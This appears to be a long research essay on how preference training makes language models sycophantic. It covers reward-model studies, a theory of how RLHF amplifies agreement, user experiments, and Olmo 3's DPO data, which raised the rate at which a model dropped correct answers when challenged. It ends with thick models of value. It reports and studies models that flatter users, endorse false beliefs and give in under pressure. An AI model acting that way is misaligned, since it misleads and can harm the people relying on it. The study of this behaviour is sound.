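In October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that it engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and then abused users' trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had built safety protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to do so (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

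### Earlier evidence from comparisons

Researchers had suspected for years that human feedback rewards agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. The researchers estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred when the others stayed the same. Being more truthful raised that chance, and so did matching the user's beliefs and preferences. No feature changed it by more than about six percentage points, but matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive.

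Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comments. For each prompt, they generated 4,096 sycophantic replies and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, scored this reply above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored the sycophantic reply below a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

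Human judges, who had no internet access, also tended to choose the correction that came with an explanation, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The judges hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so flattery can hardly explain their mistakes. More likely, the false answers persuaded them or they already held the misconceptions.

Best-of-n selection with the Claude 2 reward model made a model less likely to repeat users' mistakes, but reinforcement learning with the same reward model made it more likely to. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning started, so Sharma and colleagues conclude that pretraining and fine-tuning probably contribute too.

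Agreement isn't always a fault, of course. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how agreeable responses in three preference datasets were and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one:

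| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement is modest overall and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that this weakens the simple explanation that people generally prefer flattery and models learn it from them. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own questions. They often favoured the more agreeable answer when their moral claims were wrong.

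Even a small preference for agreement can matter, because training amplifies it just as it amplifies a small preference for longer answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a dataset may reward agreement because many of the claims in it are valid, and a model trained on it may still learn to agree in general. They didn't train any models on these datasets to test this.

### How optimisation amplifies agreement

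Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove exactly when training makes a model more sycophantic. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, such as a user's guess that muscle turns into fat without exercise. Let A be 1 if a response endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales, as in the derivation of DPO, so the change in the rate of agreement is

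Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / E[e^(r/β)].

The covariance and the average are both over the reference policy's own responses. The denominator is always positive, so training increases agreement exactly when agreeing responses tend to have a higher e^(r/β). Because A is either 0 or 1, the same change can also be written as

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / E[e^(r/β)],

where p is the share of the reference policy's responses that agree, m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) among those responses, and m₀ is the average among the correcting ones. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model agrees half the time and about 0.01 when it agrees 1% of the time. Light training therefore hardly changes a model that already corrects users almost every time.

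When β is large, optimisation is weak and e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so agreement increases if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues trace this gap in reward to the annotators. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the gap equals annotators' average log-odds of choosing an agreeing response over a correcting one. If the model holds only roughly, annotators must favour agreement by more than the fitting error to guarantee that agreeing responses have the higher average reward.

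However, the average reward can mislead about how training will change agreement. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing responses are smoothly written and beat corrections 60% of the time, a reward gap of 0.41. The rest are so fawning that they lose 99% of the time, a gap of −4.6. Agreeing responses then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is 0.09 lower than that of corrections. Very light training would make the model agree slightly less. At β = 0.1, though, the odds of agreement rise 52-fold, because training removes the fawning responses and favours the smoothly written ones that annotators prefer.

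Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on questions with known answers. They added a user's wrong guess, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt. Public reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters then scored the responses. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average.

Next they applied best-of-n selection to responses from a different model. Sycophancy rose with n where the scores had favoured agreement and fell where they had favoured correction. That model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before.

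Corrections still scored higher on most prompts, and the 30–40% may not measure agreement alone. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two sets of responses, so the agreeing ones may also have sounded more encouraging or differed in length. Deployed systems often use much larger reward models, which might separate truth from agreement better.

### A penalty for agreement

The theory also gives a correction. Developers subtract λ from the reward of every response that endorses a false belief, where

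λ = β ln(m₁/m₀)

if that is positive, and zero otherwise. In the example with smooth and crude flattery, λ is 0.1 × ln 52, or about 0.4, and the rate of agreement returns to where it started. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that endorse the false belief no more often than the reference policy does, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF result. It therefore keeps as much as possible of what else the model learned. But it only prevents an increase, so a model that endorses a false belief half the time before training will still do so afterwards.

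To apply the penalty, developers need to detect agreement reliably and know which beliefs are false. Agreement is hard to detect because users often only hint at what they think, and a response can endorse a view through what it leaves out. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may also learn to exploit the detector's errors. Penalising all agreement would remove the need to know which beliefs are false, but it would also penalise a model for correctly telling users they are right. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty, though they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward made best-of-n selection less sycophantic.

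### Why people like flattering assistants

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from Reddit, where the community had judged the person in the wrong, and read an AI response that either took that person's side or agreed with Reddit. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The table compares people who got the flattering version with those who got the other:

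| Measure | Imagined dispute | Live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of response quality | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +13% | +13% |

Participants also trusted the flattering model 6–9% more. Its users described it as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the other model's users described theirs that way.

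In the live chat, Cheng and colleagues instructed the other model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment compared flattery with disapproval and included no balanced model, so part of each difference may come from the disapproval. People rated the flattering model only 9% higher in quality than the disapproving one, which is also somewhat encouraging. The researchers measured intentions immediately after the conversation, so the study doesn't show whether anyone behaved differently later.

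Other studies, which Shapira and colleagues cite, suggest that people have less trust in systems that rarely challenge mistaken premises. These results may be compatible if flattery works mainly when people don't notice it. Cheng and colleagues expect that preferences may shift once users can recognize the flattery.

### Annotators' passing states

A person's state while judging responses could also lead them to favour agreement. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that annotators under sustained strain, for example from reading about abuse or self-harm, come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If a share f of comparisons comes from annotators in this state, and the state raises their probability of choosing the validating response by δ, that response's overall win rate rises by f × δ, however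 many comparisons the developers collect.

In one illustration, f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, so an even split becomes 53 to 47, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12. At β = 0.1, the best policy would raise the validating response's share from 50% to 77%. Shared working conditions make the effect hard to measure. If annotators work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 of them provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators.

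Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and nobody has shown that strain changes preference data. They predict that annotators will prefer validation more strongly as they are exposed to more distressing material. They also expect affected models to be unusually validating on prompts about distress or loneliness and close to normal on neutral questions. If companies had simply trained for a warmer tone, the models should be warmer on neutral questions too.

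The same calculation would apply to ChatGPT users. Someone who opens the app furious and gives a thumbs-up to a response that makes them angrier has recorded a preference they may no longer hold by evening.

### Sycophancy in newer models

Between March and August 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit disputes in which the community had judged the poster to be at fault. The models told the poster they weren't at fault in 51% of cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages written to invite undeserved agreement. The share of responses that agreed ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so sycophancy is not inevitable. The average rate was 34% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it. None of the 14 models is from late 2026.

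Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message increased undeserved agreement in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. In 2025, OpenAI had no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy, and these results provide some. But the profiles described invented people and the messages were deliberately provocative, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

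Replacing human judges with a language model doesn't necessarily reduce undeserved agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, then trained a small Llama model on the scores of an AI judge that followed them. The instructions for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training, the average rate of undeserved agreement was 39.9% with instructions that prioritised the values and 36.9% with instructions that prioritised their opposites. For all 20 values tested, the rate was higher with the instructions that prioritised the value.

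The researchers had picked those 20 because they seemed likely to produce sycophancy, and 20 values picked at random had no consistent effect. Even so, a value that most people would endorse can turn into a reward for agreement when someone writes it down carelessly. (The next section looks at sycophancy after DPO on pairs that models made.)

### Bad data or an accurate record

One could argue that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on bad data and needed better raters, because users have a stake in the answer and may be upset or mistaken when they rate it. The three datasets give this view some support, since the preference for agreement almost disappears in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore recommend more representative annotators and a better balance of valid and invalid claims.

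But the clicks may also have been accurate. A thumbs-up records that a user liked a response, and the A/B tests also suggested that users liked these responses. Shapira and colleagues likewise attribute sycophancy to people's preferences rather than to a failure of reward modelling. If preference is what people choose, as in Samuelson's definition, there was nothing to correct. The error was to treat what users liked as a measure of quality. Someone can enjoy hearing that their business plan is brilliant and still, on reflection, wish they had been told it would fail.

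This explanation fits the incident better, because collecting more clicks would only have measured the same liking more precisely. But it doesn't fit every user. The participants who described a flattering model as objective seem to have believed its assessment was honest. Their high ratings rest partly on a factual mistake, like the choices of annotators who believe a fluent falsehood, and they might rate the model lower if they learned that it takes everyone's side. A user who recognises the flattery and enjoys it anyway has made no mistake, so better information wouldn't change that rating, but the click data doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of user.

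OpenAI now says it is responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly. In Coyne's terms, it treats the clicks as evidence and keeps the authority for itself. That is reasonable when users would probably disown what they clicked on, but it also lets the company overrule preferences they would stand by. For example, a grieving person may want comfort before correction, and would still want it on reflection. OpenAI would overrule that preference if it discounted every click that favours a warmer response.

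## Olmo 3: preference training on pairs made by models

Preference training can be done without annotators or users. For Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (December 2025), language models wrote the responses, and another model or a fixed rule determined which response counted as better. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the training data, code and intermediate versions of each model with their paper, *Olmo 3*. Other researchers could therefore trace one fault, giving in to users who wrongly tell the model it is mistaken, to the stage of training that produced it.

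### Three stages and 260,000 pairs

Olmo 3 comes in two main versions. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct answers directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For Instruct, DPO used about 260,000 pairs of three kinds:

| Kind of pair | Number | Preferred response | Rejected response |
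|---|---|---|---|
| Delta learning | 125,000 | written by Qwen3-32B | written by Qwen3-0.6B |
| Judged | 125,000 | GPT-4.1's choice among several models' responses | the one GPT-4.1 rated worst |
| Longer conversations | 10,000 | written by the stronger of two models | written by the weaker |

Qwen3-32B has about 50 times as many parameters as Qwen3-0.6B. Delta learning labels the larger model's response as the preferred one without comparing the two responses, so if the smaller model writes the better answer, the label is wrong and nobody corrects it.

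The last stage rewards correct answers in mathematics, code that passes tests, and responses that meet checkable instructions. It also includes open-ended chat, which has no such check, so Qwen3-32B scores each chat response between 0 and 1. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the KL penalty from this stage and report that this didn't lead to over-optimisation. They did see a narrower version of the problem when they trained on checkable instructions alone, which raised scores on those instructions but lowered scores for chat. Mixing in the other tasks, including the judged chat, prevented this.

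### Why the gap matters

Delta-learning pairs are based on a hypothesis, proposed by Scott Geng and colleagues in 2025, that the difference in quality between the two responses matters more than the quality of either. Geng and Lambert (2026) summarise the original experiment in *Research in the Wild*. The model in training initially answered 76.0% of a set of school arithmetic problems correctly. Imitating answers from a slightly weaker model lowered that to 70.3%, and imitating a much weaker one lowered it to 46.4%. But DPO with the slightly weaker model's answers preferred to the much weaker model's raised it to 81.5%, although neither of those models was better at arithmetic than the model in training.

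Imitation moves a model towards the quality of the text it copies, whereas DPO trains it on the difference between a preferred answer and a rejected one. If the preferred answers skip fewer steps than the rejected ones, the model can learn to skip fewer steps than either of the models that wrote the answers.

Olmo 3 Think showed the same pattern. Further imitation of Qwen3-32B's responses lowered the average benchmark score of a development version from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO with those responses preferred to Qwen3-0.6B's raised it to 72.9. For Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues compared several sources of pairs:

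| Pairs used for DPO | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Judged, with newer models and a newer judge | 55.4 |
| Judged, with weak models added and the worst response rejected | 57.4 |
| Delta learning | 57.6 |
| Delta learning and judged | 60.4 |

The result in the second row was disappointing because an older dataset had already reached 55.5. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the newer models all wrote good responses, which left little contrast for DPO to learn from. They solved this by deliberately making the rejected responses worse.

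A short calculation shows what a delta-learning pair teaches. Let p_C(y) be the probability that the large model writes response y, and p_R(y) the probability that the small one does. Given two responses, one from each model, the odds that y is the large model's and y′ the small one's are

p_C(y) p_R(y′) / (p_C(y′) p_R(y)).

The Bradley–Terry formula reproduces these odds exactly if each response has the score

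r(y) = ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y)).

The score therefore measures how typical a text is of the large model compared with the small one. The best policy under the formula behind DPO multiplies each response's reference probability by (p_C/p_R)^(1/β). Correct arithmetic raises that ratio, and so does any habit, harmless or harmful, that the large model has and the small one lacks.

### Habits of the larger model

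In October 2026, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how much such habits reveal. Suppose the large model uses some feature, such as bold type, in a share p_C of its responses and the small one in a share p_R. Someone who guesses that the response with bold type is the preferred one, and tosses a coin when both or neither have it, is right with probability

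½ + ½ |p_C − p_R|,

provided that the guess goes in the right direction. With shares of 90% and 30%, bold type alone identifies 80% of the preferred responses. More prompts don't help, because the same two models write every pair. With many models in the pool, a feature that marks the winner in one pair may mark the loser in the next.

In their data, the larger model's response was longer in 82% of pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, and in 87% from two Gemma models, compared with 55% in a dataset that used many models and a judge. Responses from two sizes of OLMo 2 were about the same length, but formatting distinguished models' responses even when length didn't. On arithmetic problems, a simple classifier using only formatting features such as bold type and hash marks was 83% accurate for one pair of models and 100% accurate for another, compared with 50% by chance.

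Curci and colleagues then trained models on both kinds of data. A small OLMo 2 model gained 4.8 points on average from the judged dataset and lost 0.1 from datasets with a single pair of source models. Six other models all improved with the judged data, but three of them got worse with responses from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B. Drawing responses from nine models without a judge gave three of four models a higher average than single pairs did, but the average remained well below that from the judged data.

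These results are hard to reconcile with Olmo 3's, where delta-learning pairs did as well as judged ones. Curci and colleagues trained mostly older models and didn't remove the stylistic features to see whether performance recovered, so the shortcut is a likely but unproven cause. The two studies do agree on one benchmark, which tests following precise instructions. Delta-learning pairs alone lowered Olmo 3's score on it from 83.2 to 78.6, and adding judged pairs restored it. In Curci and colleagues' experiment, scores on this benchmark improved more than on any other when more models supplied the responses.

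Olmo 3's developers found that in a fifth of their unfiltered delta-learning pairs, the preferred response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. They capped the difference at 100 tokens for chat and longer conversations. The cap lowered mathematics scores somewhat, but staff who tried the models by hand almost always preferred the shorter answers. Human preferences therefore influenced which version the developers released, although no dataset records them. Geng and Lambert also mention that models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen, which shows that training on other models' text can pass on more than its quality.

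### Giving in to a challenge

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, looked for a habit that is harder to see than length. In August 2026 they reported a test with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer correctly. After each correct answer, the user objected with one of 11 challenges, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The rate of sycophantic agreement is the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer. For Olmo 3 Instruct with 7 billion parameters, it developed as follows:

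| Stage or variant | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 12.5% |
| After DPO | 31.6% |
| After reinforcement learning (final model) | 33.0% |
| DPO on delta-learning pairs only | 38.1% |
| DPO on judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| DPO on delta-learning pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |
| Imitation of the preferred responses only | 21.3% |

The rate more than doubled during DPO, and reinforcement learning left it there. The delta-learning pairs account for most of the rise. (In their main text, Blank and colleagues put the rate for these pairs at 35%.)

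The test measures only one form of sycophancy. DPO changed how the model responded when the user simply disagreed. When the user also named a specific wrong option, as in "the answer is B", the model gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after it. The rate was already too high for DPO to raise it much.

### What the pairs contained

Blank and colleagues searched for pairs in which the preferred response gave in to the user, but found none. Only 4% of the pairs came from conversations with more than one turn. A keyword search followed by a model's check left 11 pairs in which the user corrected a fact, usually to point out something the previous response had missed. In those 11, both responses did what the user asked, and the preferred one did it better.

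The pairs also did not reward agreement in general, which is how Shapira and colleagues explain sycophancy after RLHF. Claude Sonnet 5 rated how far each response endorsed the user's view, without knowing which response was preferred. It found agreement in about 6% of preferred responses and about 6% of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a premise, that response was preferred 10.6% of the time if the premise was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true. On the surface, these labels handle agreement better than Chatbot Arena's visitors do, and a developer who inspected them for flattery would have approved them.

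If a few thousand pairs carried the trait, removing them should make it less common. Blank and colleagues compared the model's internal vectors before and after DPO to find the direction of the change, then looked for pairs whose two responses differed in that direction. In earlier work, filtering out 30,000 pairs with this method had reduced another unwanted behaviour by 63%. Here, filtering out as many as 60,000 hardly changed the trait's rate.

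They also tried the reverse, selecting the 25,000 delta-learning pairs that looked most likely to make a model yield under pressure. With Olmo 3's own training settings, a model trained on these pairs yielded no more often than one trained on 25,000 random pairs. The rate of yielding depended mainly on the number of pairs, rising from 14.3% with 10,000 random pairs to 27.3% with 50,000 and 33.0% with 100,000. The tendency to yield seems to come from small effects spread across the whole dataset.

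### An explanation and its exceptions

Blank and colleagues trace the trait to the models that wrote the responses. Qwen3-32B switched to a wrong answer in 13.6% of cases, more than 20 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%). DPO rewards whatever is more typical of the larger model, which includes giving in. This would also explain why the trained model gave in 38.1% of the time, almost three times as often as Qwen3-32B. Imitating Qwen3-32B would pull the rate towards 13.6%, but DPO trains on the difference between the two models' responses, so it can push the rate higher.

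To test the idea, Blank and colleagues trained 15 models with different sources for the responses. The logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the trained models' rates. Six other methods that learn from preferred and rejected responses, including IPO, raised the rate at least as much as DPO did. Results from Tülu 3 8B, an earlier model from the same institute, also support the idea. DPO on its original data, which consisted of judged pairs, lowered its rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues replaced the responses with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%.

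However, the score ln(p_C/p_R) describes the responses in the training data, which are about recipes, code and geometry. It doesn't determine what a network will do when a user objects to a correct answer. Blank and colleagues substitute the ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates, and the experiments suggest that this often works, but the derivation of DPO doesn't explain why a difference in how two models write code should carry over to how they handle an objection.

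Some of the 15 models also don't fit. Each row below shows the result of DPO on a model that started at 12.5%:

| Preferred source | Its own rate | Rejected source | Its own rate | Rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 5.3% | Qwen3-4B | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.7% | Qwen3-14B | 5.3% | 6.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 27.1% | OLMo 2 7B | 46.4% | 11.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.4% | OLMo 2 32B | 27.1% | 17.9% |

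In the first two rows, preferring the slightly less sycophantic source nearly doubled the rate, and preferring the more sycophantic one halved it. Size predicts these results better than sycophancy does. In the last two rows, the larger model was less sycophantic, and the result follows sycophancy, not size. Size and sycophancy probably both affect the results, or both correlate with a third property, such as how readily a model revises what it has said.

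Training on delta-learning pairs made Olmo 3 worse at following precise instructions, which counts against the simpler explanation that DPO made the model more obedient. Obedience could explain why it gave in, since six of the 11 challenges tell it to correct itself, try again or acknowledge the mistake. Reversing the labels is not a good fix, because the model trained that way almost never gave in but scored 39.3% on the full set of exam questions, down from 56.3% before DPO, partly because many of its answers ran past the length limit without naming an option.

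Blank and colleagues suggest taking both responses in each pair from models that are about equally sycophantic, or letting a judge select from a large pool. They trained only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured sycophancy only on factual multiple-choice questions. Their advice also covers only the trait being measured, so two models matched for sycophancy may still differ in how often they refuse, hedge or invent a source.

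### Models as judges

The judged pairs are an example of AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human annotator. A developer writes a criterion, such as "prefer the more accurate answer", and the judge model applies it to every pair. This method is cheap and consistent, and the developer can change the criterion without hiring anyone, but the criterion doesn't fully determine the labels.

Suppose a model judge can tell which answer is more accurate in half of all pairs, and length has nothing to do with accuracy. When it can't tell, it picks the longer answer 70% of the time. Longer answers then win 60% of comparisons overall. DPO would amplify that preference just as it would an annotator's, although the written criterion never mentions length. Asking the same judge again would repeat the bias, whereas a second annotator might have a different one.

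Curci and colleagues cite studies in which judges favoured longer answers, certain formatting, and text from models similar to themselves. In a fifth of Olmo 3's judged pairs, the preferred response was at least 538 tokens longer, almost as often as in the delta-learning pairs, which no judge ranked. Similarity is a particular concern for Olmo 3 because Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred responses for half of the DPO data and then scored the chat responses during reinforcement learning. If Qwen3-32B favours text like its own, reinforcement learning will strengthen what Olmo 3 picked up from it during DPO.

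Model judges have the advantage that they don't get tired and have no stake in whether a short story is good. The labels in Olmo 3's data were mostly sound on prompts with false premises. But that assessment relies on Claude Sonnet 5's ratings, so it is one model's judgment of labels that other models produced.

### Preference training in 2026

Leading laboratories have moved away from the sequence that Olmo 3 uses. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) divides the history of post-training into four periods. InstructGPT established the sequence of fine-tuning, a reward model and reinforcement learning. In 2024, open projects settled on fine-tuning, DPO and verifiable rewards, while closed laboratories ran many rounds of RLHF. DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, made large-scale reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards the main method. In 2026, several developers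 began to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and search, and then combine them into one model.

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation combines the specialist models. The general model writes a response, a router passes it to the specialist for that kind of task, and training moves the general model's probability for each token towards the specialist's. In effect, this minimises the KL divergence KL(π ‖ π_T), where π is the general model and π_T the specialist. Xiaomi's MiMo Flash v2 introduced the method in January 2026, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra extended it to more than ten specialists. Other developers, including Microsoft, use ordinary fine-tuning on the specialists' outputs instead.

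Distillation needs no comparisons, but it can pass on what comparisons taught. Suppose RLHF has trained a specialist to its optimum, so that π_T = π_ref e^(r/β) / Z. Then

KL(π ‖ π_T) = E[log(π/π_ref)] − E[r]/β + log Z.

Minimising this is the same as maximising E[r − β log(π/π_ref)], which is the RLHF objective. It therefore trains the general model towards the specialist's reward, including any bias towards length or agreement, even though the reward model never scores the general model's outputs.

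*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the chip maker AMD that was trained with DPO on 150,000 of the pairs used to train Olmo 3 Think. A frozen copy of the resulting model then served as the teacher for everything except instruction following. Blank and colleagues tested the pairs for Instruct but not those for Think, so it is unclear whether AMD's model inherited a tendency to give in.

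In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers, who worked on Olmo 3, says that DPO began to disappear from leading recipes after R1, and that most developers now include preferences in the reward during reinforcement learning. Lambert guesses that DPO mainly fixes small flaws left by imitating other companies' models, which matters less to a laboratory that generates its own training data. Timbers suspects that fashion is also a factor. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super still had a traditional RLHF stage, which Timbers says brought large gains.

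It is hard to find out how much of this still rests on human judgment. Lambert, who wrote a textbook on RLHF, can say only that there is "likely some human preference data still in the loop" and that synthetic data probably plays a much bigger role. Ouyang and colleagues reported how many annotators they hired, how they tested them and which goals they told them to prioritize. But according to Liu and colleagues, the training data and methods of leading proprietary models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 remain opaque, so outsiders can't check who supplied the preferences, what instructions they followed, or which models wrote the responses.

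Blank and colleagues restricted their study to Olmo and Tülu because few developers release both their preference data and the versions of a model from before and after training on that data. Even so, the responses in the Tülu 3 data aren't labeled with the models that wrote them, so the researchers couldn't calculate how sycophantic those models were.

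## Thick models of value: the proposal to represent values separately

Tülu 3's developers could have labelled each response with the model that wrote it, but an ordering cannot record why one response was preferred to another. In December 2025, Edelman and colleagues argued that more or cleaner comparisons cannot solve this problem. They want AI systems, and the companies and governments around them, to work from explicit descriptions of what people value, which they call thick models of value.

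The name comes from philosophy. "Good" and "preferable" are thin concepts because they express approval and little else. "Honest" and "cruel" are thick because they also describe the thing being judged.

### What an ordering leaves out

Anything that affects a choice can enter an ordering. Edelman and colleagues give the examples of impulse purchases, social pressure, addiction and passing fads. Under revealed preference, the resulting choices all count as evidence of what a person wants. So a user who scrolls through a feed for three hours appears to prefer scrolling to seeing friends. If the platform makes the feed more absorbing, the extra hours look like proof of better service. OpenAI interpreted ChatGPT users' clicks in much the same way when it updated GPT-4o.

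In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen similarly objected that economists expect one ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, moral opinions and actual choices. Sen distinguished these using the idea of commitment, which means choosing something one expects to be worse for oneself. Suppose a shopper pays more for a shirt because the cheaper one comes from a sweatshop, and is no happier for it. Her choice expresses a moral conviction, and an economist would be wrong to read it as a gain in her welfare. The first section's example of the dinner guest who leaves the last apple comes from Sen.

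An ordering without reasons also gives little guidance on new cases. Suppose two annotators prefer honest criticism of a short story to praise, one because criticism helps the writer improve and the other because she thinks deceiving people is disrespectful. Their choices agree until a user shares a story that has already been published. The first annotator now sees little point in listing its faults, while the second would still answer honestly, and no one could have predicted this disagreement from their earlier comparisons.

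Edelman and colleagues see the same loss in public disputes. If one group defends free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another wants limits on it to protect people's dignity, each can challenge the other's reasons. If the groups give only their opposite rankings, they have nothing to discuss. An ordering also can't show that a change of mind was an improvement, so it would represent a society's rejection of slavery only as a change in ranking.

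Edelman and colleagues' last objection is that preference orderings leave out shared norms. An ordering can record that audiences applaud, but not that applause is how an audience shows appreciation. People also vote because they consider what would happen if everyone acted as they do, even though a single vote almost never decides an election. An economist can explain this by assigning utility to the act of voting itself. Edelman and colleagues accept that such models are possible but find them a poor fit, because the added utility matches the behaviour without explaining why the same person also refuses to dodge fares.

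Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the result of a longer process. In their model, a person evaluates the options by several separate standards, such as honesty and kindness, weighs the results against one another where possible, and then decides. A comparison records only the decision. They conclude that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as the standards for a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate them.

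### Repairing the preferences

Economists and philosophers have long known that people's choices can mislead, and have proposed corrections. In the 1970s, John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show from their true preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. By this test, an annotator who picked a medical answer without realizing its dose was wrong truly prefers an answer with the right dose. Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy, but this requires a moral judgment, because a sadist may be fully informed.

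Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a method that stays closer to observed choices. It counts A as better than B only if the person never chooses B when A is available. If an annotator picks A over B in the morning and B over A at the end of a long shift, the method ranks neither above the other. To get a ranking, someone has to declare one of the two situations suspect and discard its choices, and the ranking depends on which situation they discard.

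A different approach uses preferences about preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it, and Sen suggested ranking whole preference orderings in this way. The higher-level preference often seems closer to what the person values, but it can come from social pressure, as when someone wishes they were more ambitious because their parents want them to be.

Edelman and colleagues object that each repair depends mainly on a judgment that the ordering doesn't supply. Someone has to decide what counts as full information, which conditions distort a choice, or which level of preference has authority. They add that outside judgment is needed even before anyone makes a choice, because developers can ask about only a tiny share of all possible pairs and must select which ones. To find out whether a person has integrity, for example, developers have to ask about cases such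 as keeping a promise under pressure, and whoever picks those cases already has an idea of what integrity is.

The charge is correct, but it applies more to some repairs than to others. Correcting the wrong dose takes only a medical reference book, while deciding whether grief distorts a person's wish for comfort takes a theory of the good life. Borrowing a judgment isn't itself a fault, since thick models also have to get their judgments from somewhere. The charge mainly refutes the claim that preference methods are neutral about what matters.

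### Goals and mistakes that predict the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a formal counterpart to this criticism in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showing that behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

Take an annotator who picks a flattering response over an honest one 88% of the time. Let g be how much more she values the flattering response, κ how closely her choices follow her values, and b a bias she would disown, such as a weakness for compliments. She picks the flattering response with probability σ(κg + b), and very different explanations predict the same 88%:

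| Explanation | g | κ | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| She values flattery | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| She values both equally but has a weakness for compliments | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| She values honesty but has a stronger weakness | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| She values honesty and systematically chooses what she values less | −2 | −1 | 0 |

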